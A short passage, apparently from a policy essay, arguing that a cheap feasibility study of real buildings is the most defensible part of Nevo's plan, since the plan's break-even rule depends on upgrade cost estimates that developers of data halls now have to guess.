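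The feasibility study is the easiest part of Nevo's plan to defend against all of these objections. It would cost very little compared with a single data hall, and it would examine real buildings to estimate what an upgrade would involve. The break-even rule depends on that estimate, which developers now have to guess. No such study seems to be public.
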